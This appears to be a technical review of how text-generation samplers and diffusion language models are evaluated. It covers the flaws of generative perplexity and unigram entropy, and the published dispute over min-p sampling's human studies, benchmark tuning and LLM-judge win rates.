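Although lower diversity tends to bring higher ratings, the most probable text is not the most highly rated. Zhang and colleagues had workers rate 100 continuations that ranged from very improbable to very probable under the model. Average ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58 and then fell, a decline they named the likelihood trap. For a 30-token text, a log-probability of −58 is an average probability of about 14% per token.

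One of their prompts is about the Atlanta Falcons football team. A continuation with a log-probability of −74 reads like a normal sports report, while one at −14 starts copying the prompt. For another prompt, about a telephone menu, a continuation at −229 is gibberish, one at −86 is sensible and one at −23 repeats the prompt. Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the turning point, so ordinary sampling seldom produces such text. Methods that search for the most probable text do produce it, which fits the loops that Holtzman and colleagues had seen in GPT-2.

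Zhang and colleagues also built a sampler that favoured whole texts with high probability but discarded any above the turning point. Raters still liked its output less than every other method's at the same entropy. Human writers, after all, don't consistently choose probable words. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human texts through five open models and found that top-k with k = 10 would have excluded 18% of the tokens the writers chose, and top-p at 0.9 would have excluded 8%.

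### Generative perplexity

A score based on probability has nevertheless become standard for diffusion language models. These models start from blanks or random noise and fill in or correct many positions at once, over a chosen number of steps. Researchers have long compared ordinary language models by the probability they assign to human text, which is easy to compute. A diffusion model can arrive at the same text by an enormous number of routes, and adding up the probabilities of all of them is infeasible.

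Researchers therefore turn the test round and have another model score the diffusion model's output. The result is generative perplexity, which Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, write in a form equivalent to this:

GenPPL = exp(−(1/L) × average of log R(x))

Here x is a generated text of L tokens, R(x) is the probability that a fixed scorer (usually GPT-2 Large) assigns to it, and the average is over the generator's outputs. A value of 17 means the scorer gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/17. Lower values count as better.

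A generator can get the best possible score by always emitting a text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability, because an average over several texts can't beat the value for that one. Suppose that only three one-token texts exist and that the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A generator that reproduces these probabilities exactly has a generative perplexity of 2.80. One that always emits the first text has a generative perplexity of 2.00, so it appears better.

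The logarithm of the score, multiplied by L, splits into two parts:

L × log GenPPL = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

H(G) is the entropy of the generator's whole texts. KL(G‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's probabilities are from the scorer's and is zero when they are identical. Perplexity can therefore fall because the generator has come closer to the scorer or because it has become less diverse, and the score alone doesn't show which.

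Researchers usually add a check called unigram entropy. They count how often each token occurs within a single text, compute the entropy of those frequencies and average it over texts. A text that repeats one word has an entropy of zero, and human web pages of about 1,000 tokens average about 5.4 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). The check doesn't measure how much one text differs from the next.

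### Two samplers on one curve

Early papers on masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks, reported lower generative perplexity than ordinary models. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, traced this lead to rounding. The software drew tokens with 32-bit random numbers, which are too coarse to select very rare tokens often enough, and this had an effect like lowering the temperature. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, measured the effect on MDLM, a public model. With 1,024 steps, its perplexity was 107.1 using 64-bit numbers and 42.5 using 32-bit numbers, while unigram entropy fell only from 5.63 to 5.33.

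The earlier soup example shows how a hidden shift of this kind can reverse a ranking. Suppose each text is a single token and the unmodified model is the scorer. Sampler A applies the temperature correctly, while sampler B has a fault that multiplies every requested temperature by 0.8. B at 1.0 is then the same as A at 0.8, and every other setting of B also matches a setting of A, so both samplers have the same curve.

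| Sampler and setting | Actual temperature | Generative perplexity | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.53 | 1.26 |
| B at 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.15 | 1.13 |
| A at 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.15 | 1.13 |
| A at 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.95 | 1.05 |

If both samplers run at temperature 1.0, B's developer can report that B has 11% lower perplexity. Someone who runs A at 0.7 and B at 1.0 can report that A has lower perplexity. Both reports would be accurate, but both would omit that the sampler with lower perplexity also had lower entropy. When the samplers are compared at equal entropy, with A at 0.8 and B at 1.0, their perplexities are the same.

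Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, found such reversals among three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI. Varying their temperatures between 0.875 and 1 changed which model had the lowest perplexity. The models' entropies looked normal throughout, ranging from 5.28 to 5.69 with 64 steps, while most human texts in the same corpus fall between 5.21 and 5.66. Comparing whole curves of perplexity against entropy was more informative but did not produce a single winner. Duo had the lowest perplexity at the entropy typical of human text, while CANDI did best when the models were matched on perplexity.

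The practice has begun to spread. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) uses temperature 1 for its main comparisons but adds a sweep for each method. At equal entropy, its model RePlaid beats earlier models that work on continuous values and is competitive with those that work directly on tokens.

### Four samplers with no model behind them

A curve is only as good as the two measures on its axes. To test generative perplexity and unigram entropy together, Franca and Tong built four samplers that involve no trained model and use only counts from a body of text:

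- Top-k IID draws every token independently from the k most common tokens, in proportion to their frequency.
- Mirror-k fills the first half of the text in this way and copies it into the second half.
- Periodic-k lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is full. It involves no randomness, so every output is identical.
- Phrase bank-m strings together five-token phrases, drawn at random from the m most common.

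All four produce nonsense. The output of Periodic-400 begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and". On LM1B, a collection of news sentences, Periodic-64 still scored 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human text and 72.1 for the best trained diffusion model. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Periodic-400 scored 19.6, close to human text at 17.1, and only one trained model did better. Other list lengths scored between 4.73 and 7.14, far below human text, and their unigram entropies were in the same range as those of the trained models.

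The trick works because the scorer can easily predict a list once it starts to repeat. The LM1B texts are 128 tokens long, so Periodic-64 goes through its list exactly twice. Unigram entropy stays high because the list's 64 different tokens appear equally often, which gives log 64, or 4.16 nats, compared with 4.33 for human text.

Well-written text can also get misleadingly good scores. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 512 passages from OpenWebText, with a generative perplexity of 15.14 and a unigram entropy of 5.443, and replaced them with 512 copies of one well-chosen passage. Perplexity fell to 6.43 and entropy rose to 5.735, both improvements. They could also use one defect to hide another. A mixture of repetitive texts and texts stitched together from unrelated sources had almost the same average entropy as the originals, 5.437, and a perplexity 25% lower.

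Amin and colleagues prove that no pair of scores can avoid the problem if each is computed by scoring texts separately and then averaging. A generator's result is then a weighted average of the results for single texts. If the two scores are plotted on two axes, the best achievable averages lie at the points for single texts or on straight lines between two of them. A generator that produces only two texts can therefore reach any optimal combination of the two scores. Replacing the scorer with a more capable model or a human reader changes which two texts are best but not the conclusion.

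This also limits the method of Pynadath and colleagues. Their comparison of curves by unigram entropy relies on unigram entropy ranking generators in the same order as the entropy of their whole texts. They argue that this assumption is reasonable for the models they study, but Periodic-400 violates it. Periodic-400 has lower perplexity and higher unigram entropy than the diffusion model Plaid, so their criterion would place it closer to human-like text, although the entropy of its whole texts is zero.

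### How rankings changed under other measures

Franca and Tong next compared whole collections of text from twelve trained models and their own four samplers with human text, using 1,024 texts from each. One of their six measures, MAUVE, groups texts by features taken from a language model and scores how much the human and generated collections overlap, with 1 meaning complete overlap. The table gives some of the OpenWebText results. The last column gives each generator's average rank among the sixteen across all six measures.

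| Generator | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 | – |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 | 12.00 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 | 15.08 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 | 4.00 |
| Ordinary language model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 | 2.58 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 5.52 | 0.871 | 2.83 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 | 5.08 |

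Among the trained models, CoBit-M had the best perplexity but the worst mean rank. Its texts resembled one another far more than the other trained models' texts did. MDLM had the worst perplexity of all sixteen generators but came fourth on the other measures. All four untrained samplers ranked below every trained model.

Perplexity still appears to be a fair guide to the fluency of single texts from models that don't exploit the score. Among the twelve trained models, its ranking correlated at 0.90 with that of Nemotron, an LLM judge that compared pairs of texts for readability and coherence. But Nemotron, like perplexity, assessed each text without reference to the rest of the collection, so a generator that repeated one excellent article would do well on both measures.

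Franca and Tong also describe weaknesses in the other measures. MAUVE gives higher scores when it has fewer texts to work with, and one model fell from fourth to eighth as the number of texts rose from 128 to 1,024. Changing the model that supplies the features moved another model from second to ninth. Franca and Tong's own new measure compares how well one collection helps to compress the other, but it uses at most about two and a half characters of preceding context, which is too little to detect an incoherent argument. Another LLM judge, MiniMax-M3, did not choose a winner in 93% of comparisons.

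They also ran a small human study, in which nine people made 300 usable comparisons of 35-word openings. Two of the models, ELF-M and Plaid, came out ahead of the human text. That is probably due more to the short extracts and small samples than to the models, since each generator took part in fewer than 50 comparisons. Franca and Tong interpret the results only as broad tiers.

Another problem is that they ran each model only at its developers' recommended settings, so their table compares single points rather than curves. Amin and colleagues show how much settings can matter for MDLM. At temperature 0.9 and with 32-bit numbers, it reached a perplexity of 41.3 in 64 steps, compared with 107.1 in 1,024 steps at the standard setting. This made MDLM, a 2024 model, competitive with several of its successors. But the successors stayed at the standard setting in that comparison, which favored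 MDLM. The same change roughly halved the perplexity of one successor, DiDi-Instruct.

To test whether the text had improved, Amin and colleagues gave an LLM judge groups of eight outputs from the same generator without naming it. The judge scored each output for quality and sorted the group by content to score its diversity, both out of 10. With 16 steps, the new setting raised MDLM's quality from 3.85 to 4.36 and its diversity from 6.00 to 7.57. It also raised both scores at 64, 256 and 1,024 steps. Four other judges also gave the new setting higher quality scores at every number of steps, and across all five judges, diversity was higher in 16 of 20 comparisons.

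A lower temperature improved quality without the usual loss of diversity. The likely reason is that diffusion models draw several tokens at once without coordinating them, so a model that gives similar probabilities to "New York" and "Los Angeles" may produce "New Angeles". Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities, which makes such mismatches rarer. The diversity score counts only usable outputs, and with 16 steps the share of unusable ones fell from 13.3% to 6.6%.

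Amin and colleagues used the same method to compare MDLM with DiDi-Instruct. With 16 steps and both models at the standard setting, perplexity strongly favoured DiDi-Instruct, whose score was 4.6 times lower. The judge scored the two equally for quality but gave DiDi-Instruct 2.6 points less for diversity. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated blocks of sensible sentences, which are easy to predict for the model used to compute perplexity. The comparison used only 40 outputs per model at each setting, but DiDi-Instruct had the lower diversity score in all eight combinations of step count and sampler setting that they tried.

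## Min-p sampling: the published evidence and its reanalysis

Much like Entropix, min-p began as an idea that hobbyists recommended to one another before anyone had tested it formally. It was later tested in benchmarks and human studies and went through peer review, so there is far more evidence to examine than there is for Entropix. Andrew Baker devised the rule and shared it with people who ran language models on their own computers, and Minh Nguyen later organised the experiments. In *Min P Sampling*, the first version of their paper, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) explain that they included a creative-writing test because many users had reported preferring min-p for such writing at high temperatures.

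The expanded paper, *Turning Up the Heat*, claimed that min-p improved both quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues gave a talk on it at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, where it had the 18th highest review score of all submissions. In June 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch re-examined the same evidence in *Turning Down the Heat* and concluded that it supported neither claim. In a blog post, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer traces their interest to a Stanford doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student had come to suspect that all samplers were about equally good, and that he could make any of them look best by choosing which results to show.

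### Why min-p should help at high temperature

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the temperature and on the difference between their scores. Min-p with a fraction b therefore amounts to a limit on how far a token's score may fall below the top one:

z(top) − z(i) ≤ T × ln(1/b)

With b = 0.1, the limit is 2.30 at temperature 1 and 6.91 at temperature 3. It doesn't depend on how many other tokens are on the list, whereas top-p's cutoff does. Suppose one good token scores 15 points above 50,000 equally poor ones. At temperature 1 it has a probability of 98.5%, and both rules keep only that token. At temperature 3 its probability falls to 0.3%, because each of the 50,000 poor tokens gains a little. Top-p at 0.9 then keeps almost 45,000 poor tokens. Min-p at 0.1 still keeps only the good one, because the 15-point difference is well above the limit of 6.91.

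Min-p allows more candidate words when the model gives none of them a high probability. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, a fantasy story breaks off after "The battle that ensued". The probability of the most likely next word, "was", falls from 70.3% at temperature 1 to 11.9% at temperature 3, and min-p keeps "lasted", "between", "left" and other reasonable continuations, much as top-p does. Min-p should therefore produce varied text where many words fit, without making risky choices where only one does.

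Benchmark scores at high temperatures agree with this reasoning. The table gives the results for Mistral Large, a 123-billion-parameter model, on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Basic sampling means drawing from the temperature-adjusted probabilities without truncation.

| Temperature | Basic | Top-p, 0.9 | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.7% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
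| 1.0 | 31.3% | 34.4% | 34.6% |
| 1.5 | 29.0% | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| 2.0 | 20.1% | 21.2% | 27.5% |
| 3.0 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 22.8% |
| 4.0 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 13.8% |

The gap can be even larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At temperature 3, Llama 3.1 70B solved 61.0% of them with min-p (set to 0.2) but 0.1% with top-p (set to 0.9). Differences this large can't be due to chance, and they confirm that min-p slows the collapse that high temperatures cause.

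The best score in the table is 40.2%, from top-p at temperature 0.5. At temperature 3, min-p scores slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These results don't show that anyone should use a high temperature. Someone who wants correct answers gains far more from lowering the temperature than from changing the sampler, so using min-p at high temperatures needs some other justification, and the obvious candidate is diversity.

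Nguyen and colleagues tested accuracy and diversity together. They had Mistral 7B answer GSM8K problems several times, took a majority vote, and measured the diversity of the correct answers. At the same level of diversity, min-p's best settings were more accurate than top-p's. But the min-p settings were spread much more widely across the plot of accuracy against diversity, so part of the lead could reflect which settings they tried. In a later comparison, Troshin and colleagues found no such lead.

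### The first human study

Mathematics problems are a poor test of a sampler whose users want better stories, so Nguyen and colleagues recruited 70 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They excluded 16 who failed attention checks. The remaining 54 read stories that Llama 3 70B wrote for the prompt "Write me a creative story?"

There were six conditions, made up of three temperatures and two levels of truncation. In the "low diversity" conditions, top-p was 0.1 and min-p 0.2. In the "high diversity" conditions, top-p was 0.9 and min-p 0.05. Participants read three short samples per sampler in each condition and rated the set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. These are the average ratings that Nguyen and colleagues originally published:

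| Temperature | Condition | Quality, min-p | Quality, top-p | Diversity, min-p | Diversity, top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low diversity | 7.06 | 5.96 | 5.83 | 2.40 |
| 2 | Low diversity | 7.62 | 5.43 | 6.91 | 1.83 |
| 3 | Low diversity | 7.74 | 5.75 | 7.60 | 2.25 |
| 1 | High diversity | 8.02 | 7.67 | 7.74 | 7.04 |
| 2 | High diversity | 7.98 | 7.75 | 7.96 | 7.66 |
| 3 | High diversity | 7.57 | 7.11 | 7.66 | 7.49 |

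Min-p has the higher average in all 12 comparisons, but its large leads are all in the low-diversity conditions, where top-p was set to 0.1. This setting is close to greedy decoding because the most likely token usually has a probability above 10%. In the soup example, top-p at 0.1 keeps only "hot", while min-p at 0.2 keeps "hot", "cold" and "good". Three stories from a nearly greedy sampler will be nearly identical, and participants rated their diversity at about 2 out of 10. A looser top-p would have removed much of min-p's lead in these conditions.

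The published table also left out a third of the ratings, 648 of 1,944 (54 people × 6 conditions × 3 samplers × 2 ratings). According to Schaeffer, participants had also rated basic sampling, but neither the October 2024 paper nor the version the conference reviewers read mentioned those ratings. Nguyen and colleagues added them in March 2025, after the critics had pointed out the omission and peer review had ended. Without basic sampling as a control, readers can't tell whether either truncation rule improved the stories.

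Participants had also written about which stories they liked. Nguyen and colleagues reported that these comments frequently favoured min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues reclassified the comments and found that more people explicitly preferred basic sampling than min-p, with min-p only slightly ahead of top-p. One participant wrote that basic sampling "was more engaging, it aroused my curiosity". Schaeffer and colleagues knew which answers would help their case when they classified the comments, but the comments are public and anyone can repeat the classification.

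Both sides' statistics are weakened because all 54 participants read the same stories, with only three samples from each sampler in each condition. Adding raters would give a more precise estimate of how much people liked those three samples, but it wouldn't show how good the sampler's stories usually are. If min-p happened to produce one unusually good story, that story could raise all 54 ratings. The t-tests in this dispute account only for variation between raters, so they make differences between samplers look more certain than they are.

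### One pooled test or twelve

Nguyen and colleagues supported their conclusion with a paired t-test, which compares each person's ratings of two samplers and checks whether the average difference is too large to attribute to chance. They reported a p-value below 0.05, which means that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the samplers were equal.

Schaeffer reports that the original analysis pooled the quality and diversity ratings from all six conditions into a single test. In the published averages, min-p leads top-p by 3.19 points across the six low-diversity comparisons and by 0.37 across the six high-diversity ones. The pooled average lead is 1.78 points, and about 90% of it comes from the low-diversity conditions, where top-p was set to 0.1. A significant result means that min-p did better on average over this mixture of conditions. It doesn't justify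 the claim that min-p "consistently scored higher" across all settings, because a large lead in some conditions can hide the lack of one in others. The 648 pairs of ratings in the pooled test also come from only 54 people, and treating those pairs as independent overstates how much information they contain.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead tested each comparison in the high-diversity conditions separately. This gave 12 tests, one for each combination of three temperatures, two ratings and two rival samplers. Five had p-values below 0.05, all in min-p's favour.

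Running many tests raises the chance of a false positive. If all the samplers were equal and the 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/12, or 0.0042. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, even if the tests are not independent. Only one of the 12 comparisons passed. With a stricter starting threshold of 0.01, Schaeffer counts two significant results before the correction and none after it.

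He also proposes an intersection-union test, which is meant for claims that something holds in every case. Its null hypothesis is that min-p is not better in at least one of the 12 comparisons. Rejecting this requires a significant result in every comparison, so the largest p-value determines the result, and the test needs no correction for multiple tests. The largest p-value was 0.378, far above any usual threshold.

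This test matches the wording of the original claim, but it is very hard to pass. Even if min-p were better in all 12 comparisons, and each comparison had an independent 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that all 12 succeeded would be 0.8¹², or about 7%. Failing the test therefore means that the data don't prove consistent superiority, but it is very weak evidence about whether min-p is better on average.

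Schaeffer and colleagues go too far for the same reason when they write that their reanalysis "demonstrates min-p did not outperform baselines". A non-significant result doesn't demonstrate equality. If the samplers were equal, twelve tests would produce an average of 0.6 p-values below 0.05, and these data produced five. The five results aren't independent confirmations, because the comparisons share participants and stories, but they fit a small advantage for min-p better than no advantage, at least for the particular stories people read.

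Excluding the low-diversity conditions also mattered because it removed the half of the data in which min-p did best. Schaeffer gives two reasons for excluding them: min-p's main promise was high quality together with high diversity, and Nguyen had publicly described the low settings as "quite experimental". Another reason is that top-p at 0.1 is extremely strict. In those conditions, min-p at 0.2 does beat top-p at 0.1, but that result is of little use to anyone who wouldn't set top-p that low.

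### The second human study

Nguyen and colleagues responded to the criticism with a new study. They used more common settings, paid participants more and gave them 45 minutes instead of 30. Participants now read one complete story per setting rather than three short samples, and were told to penalise incoherence. In the first study, people had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a temperature-3 story containing phrases such as "water cascader down massive cavern".

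Nguyen and colleagues also changed the software, after discovering that their first program applied temperature after truncation, the reverse of what they recommend. By the conversion given earlier for the soup example, a min-p of 0.05 applied before temperature 3 keeps the same tokens as 0.37 applied after it. The stories in the first study had therefore come from much stricter samplers than readers would have assumed. But the order can't fully explain why the text at temperature 3 was readable, because basic sampling has no truncation and should have been just as incoherent in either order. Some other limit, perhaps a default setting in the software, may also have affected the output.

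The new quality ratings were as follows. "Stricter" means top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1, and "looser" means 0.95 and 0.05.

| Temperature | Truncation | Basic | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stricter | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| 1 | Looser | 7.20 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2 | Stricter | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| 2 | Looser | 1.30 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3 | Stricter | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |
| 3 | Looser | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

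Min-p is far ahead in two rows, with 6.03 against 1.37 and 5.80 against 1.23. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as confirmation of min-p's main advantage, and it is good evidence that min-p's output stays readable at temperatures where the other samplers produce gibberish. But both of these min-p scores are lower than every sampler's score at temperature 1. In their best rows, min-p scores 7.57, basic sampling 7.43 and top-p 7.37, with standard errors of 0.22 to 0.27.

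The table also happens to show how noisy the ratings are. Basic sampling has no truncation setting, so its two rows at temperature 1 describe the same sampler. Their ratings differ by 0.23, which is more than min-p's lead over basic sampling in either row (0.14 and 0.13). Top-p at 0.9 was rated higher at temperature 2 than at temperature 1, another sign that each rating depends partly on how well a single story happened to turn out.

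Whether min-p offers more diversity in exchange for lower quality depends largely on one disputed number. For min-p at 0.05 and temperature 2, Nguyen and colleagues report a diversity rating of 7.80, the highest in the study. Schaeffer calculates 5.80 from their public data, but the latest version of the paper still has 7.80. If 7.80 is right, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers quality from 7.33 to 6.03 but raises diversity from 6.63 to 7.80, which some users would accept. If 5.80 is right, both ratings fall, and the highest diversity rating is instead 7.10, for min-p at 0.1 and temperature 2, with top-p close behind at 6.97. In either case, the ratings may reflect something closer to originality than diversity, because someone who reads one story per setting can't judge how much a sampler's stories differ.

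### Equal tuning on GSM8K

Nguyen and colleagues concluded from their benchmarks that min-p was superior "across benchmarks and temperatures". But a method's best score tends to rise with the number of settings its developer tries, even if every setting is equally good. For Llama 3.2 3B on GPQA, they contrast a best min-p score of 32.4% with 27.2% for greedy decoding. With 448 questions, the standard error of one such score is about 2.1 points, so the best of a dozen equally good settings could look more than three points better through luck. With top-p at 0.9, the same model scored 30.4%, two points below the best min-p score.

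Best-of-N analysis removes this advantage by comparing samplers after the same amount of tuning. An experimenter tests many settings for each sampler, then repeatedly draws N of that sampler's settings at random and records the best score in each draw. The average of these scores estimates the best score someone could expect after trying N settings.

Suppose sampler A has four possible settings, which score 60, 70, 76 and 78, and sampler B has four that score 74, 75, 76 and 77. There are six ways to pick two of A's settings, and the better one in each pair scores 70, 76, 78, 76, 78 or 78, an average of 76. The same calculation for other budgets gives this table:

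| Settings tried | Expected best, A | Expected best, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| 4 | 78.0 | 77.0 |

B is better for someone who will try one or two settings, and A is better for someone who will try three or four. Either one can win if more of its settings are tried. If A's developer tries all four settings of A and one of B, A leads by 2.5 points on average, but if all four settings of B and one of A are tried, B leads by 6 on average.

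Schaeffer and his co-authors applied this method to GSM8K. They tested 18 models with basic sampling, top-k, top-p and min-p, using 31 temperatures, six settings per sampler and three seeds. Each truncation rule therefore had 186 combinations of temperature and setting, or 558 runs per model. They averaged the three seeds, then calculated the expected best score for every N from 1 to 100, with 150 repetitions each. At equal budgets, the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 models, and top-p did better for the other three.

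Nguyen and colleagues objected that the critics had used a prompt format intended for Llama models on all the others. The critics had copied the format from Nguyen and colleagues' example code, but the critics reran the sweep with the standard format. The results were nearly the same, except that min-p now scored higher than its rivals on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

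These two exceptions may not be reliable. *Min-P, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), the page that hosts their code, reports that their test software formats prompts incorrectly for exactly these two Gemma models. They noticed the error while adding three more benchmarks but did not update the software, to keep all their runs comparable. They don't connect the error with min-p's lead, and it would affect all four samplers, but rerunning those models with updated software would show whether the lead is real.

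The sweep is good evidence against the claim that min-p gives higher benchmark scores in general. It is much weaker evidence about the use people recommend min-p for, because GSM8K gives no credit for variety and many models did best at low temperatures. At temperature 0, all four samplers amount to greedy decoding and give the same answer, so their best scores were likely to be close whatever happened at higher temperatures.

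The range of settings also affects the comparison. With temperatures up to 3, a random draw will often pick one at which basic sampling and top-p fail completely. This favours min-p when N is small, but the effect fades as N grows because each sampler almost always has a good setting among its N. Someone who already knows to stay below temperature 1 would see a different curve. Testing min-p's value for stories would require the same equal-budget analysis on story ratings, comparing quality at equal diversity as Zhang and colleagues did for other samplers.

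### Win rates from an LLM judge

Nguyen and colleagues tested creative writing with an LLM judge, taking some of their results from Ilya Gusev, an independent evaluator. Openchat-3.5 wrote the stories, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each setting's stories with those from basic sampling at temperature 1. A win rate above 50% therefore means only that the judge preferred a setting to that baseline. These rows come from the full table, which Nguyen and colleagues published later. Each row is based on nearly 700 comparisons and has a 95% margin of error of about ±3.7 percentage points.

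| Sampler and setting | Temperature | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Min-p, 0.1 | 1.5 | 56.5% |
| Min-p, 0.1, different seed | 1.5 | 52.9% |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 1.0 | 52.0% |
| Top-p, 0.98 | 0.8 | 51.3% |
| Top-p, 0.98 | 1.0 | 50.4% |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 1.0 | 50.2% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 1.0 | 50.1% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 1.0 | 50.1% |

The paper's main table reports a 56.5% win rate for min-p at temperature 1.5. With another seed, the same setting won 52.9%, so it lost more than half of its lead over the reference. Such a drop is common when researchers pick the best of many noisy results. The full table has 13 min-p settings at a fixed temperature, nine top-p settings and two basic sampling settings. If the 13 were equally good, random error alone could make the best one look about three points better than it was. Four of the nine top-p settings were at temperature 1.5, where top-p performed very poorly, so top-p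 effectively had even fewer settings to choose from.

The main table's comparison at temperature 1 also favoured min-p, with 52.0% against 50.1% for top-p. The min-p figure was the higher of the results for 0.05 and 0.1, while the top-p figure was the lowest of three. Schaeffer calls this apparent selective reporting. Nguyen and colleagues say that their main tables use the settings with the best overall results for each method, but that rule would have given top-p 50.4%. The selection did little harm, because even the original gap of 1.9 points was well within the margin of error. If the table had paired min-p at 0.1 with top-p at 0.98, top-p would have led by 0.3 points, which is also within the margin of error.

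Schaeffer has another objection, which is that this design never compares min-p with top-p directly. Both have a win rate against basic sampling, and readers naturally assume that the one with the higher rate is better. That inference requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Schaeffer cites research suggesting that LLM judges' preferences often aren't. Cycles can arise even if the judge has a perfectly consistent ranking for every individual prompt, as in this invented example:

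| Share of prompts | Judge's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 40% | Top-p, min-p, basic |
| 20% | Min-p, basic, top-p |
| 40% | Basic, top-p, min-p |

In a direct comparison, top-p beats min-p on 80% of these prompts. But a table of win rates against basic sampling would show min-p 20 points ahead, because min-p beats basic sampling on 60% of the prompts and top-p does so on 40%.

Using a common reference reduces the number of comparisons. Judging each of the 13 min-p settings directly against each of the nine top-p settings would take 117 comparisons, while judging all 22 against one reference takes 22. But to test the paper's claim, it would have been enough to choose one setting of each sampler in advance and have the judge compare those two directly.

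Nguyen and colleagues later ran a direct comparison that was fairer in several ways. They gave min-p and top-p three settings each, had Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B write stories from three prompts, and randomised the order in which the judge, a GPT-4 model, saw each pair. Averaged over temperatures from 0.5 to 5, min-p scored higher on all five criteria, for example 2.96 out of 10 against 2.26 for narrative flow. The scores are low because much of the average came from temperatures at which both samplers did badly.

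The results at temperature 1 are more relevant to ordinary use and are among the best evidence for min-p. Min-p scored higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, which covered three pairs of settings, two models and five criteria. With Mistral 7B, min-p at 0.1 scored 6.89 for creativity, compared with 5.33 for top-p at 0.95. But the 30 comparisons are far from independent, because the same stories were rated on all five criteria, and the test used only three prompts.

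Nguyen and colleagues also paired the settings poorly, comparing min-p at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with top-p at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 respectively. Min-p gets stricter across these pairs while top-p gets looser, so the last pair compares strong truncation with almost none. Nobody measured how much the stories differed from one another, so the study can't show whether min-p would still do better than an equally strict top-p.

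### Popularity as evidence

The reviewed paper also cited min-p's popularity, stating that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories (code projects) used it and that these had 1.1 million stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. (The abstract by Schaeffer and colleagues gives 49,000 repositories, but Schaeffer's post and the correction by Nguyen and colleagues both give 54,000.) The critics added up the stars of the major language-model projects they knew of and reached only about 453,000. The original figures came from searching GitHub for the method's name, which also finds many unrelated files. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the figures from the final paper.

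They now point out that widely used programs such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM include min-p as an option, and that more than 290,000 repositories depend on Transformers. A narrower search found over 13,000 files that mention min-p beside other sampling settings. Schaeffer considers the new statement misleading too, because most people who use these programs never touch the option, and he compares it to an author taking credit for the whole library that holds their book. Inclusion in these programs is a real achievement and shows that their maintainers thought min-p worth offering, but it doesn't show how many people use it.

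Even accurate adoption figures would be weak evidence of quality. Min-p is free, simple and easy to switch on, and at temperature 1 few users could tell its output from that of top-p. It could therefore have spread through recommendations whether it was slightly better than the alternatives or just no worse. Popularity is better evidence that a method has no obvious drawbacks, since people would probably abandon a setting that often ruined their stories. Yet one conference reviewer called the 54,000 repositories "very impressive", and the area chair, who oversaw the reviews, repeated the remark in support of the paper.

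### Later samplers and high temperature

Developers of newer samplers still treat high temperature as an important test. *Min-k Sampling*, by Ding, Li and colleagues, describes top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature and proposes a rule that works on the model's raw scores. P-less sampling, from ICLR 2026, calculates its threshold from the whole probability distribution at every step, and its developers also emphasise that it holds up at high temperatures.

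A simple control for claims that a new sampler beats min-p at high temperature is to include min-p applied before temperature in the comparison. In that order, min-p keeps every token whose score is within ln(1/b) of the top score, a limit that doesn't depend on temperature, so the same tokens survive at every temperature. If a new sampler beats min-p at temperature 3 when min-p is applied after temperature, as is usual, its lead may come from this property alone, which min-p users can already get by swapping the two steps. The new sampler would also have to beat the best settings of top-p and basic sampling near temperature 1, since users can choose those instead.

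## Image guidance methods compared with a stronger setting of the old one

The guidance scale in an image generator does much the same job as temperature. Raising it makes images follow the prompt more closely but vary less. Researchers have proposed many replacements for the standard guidance method, usually with tables showing better automatic scores for their images. But raising the scale of the standard method can also improve those scores, so such a table may show only that the new method acts like a stronger setting of the old one.

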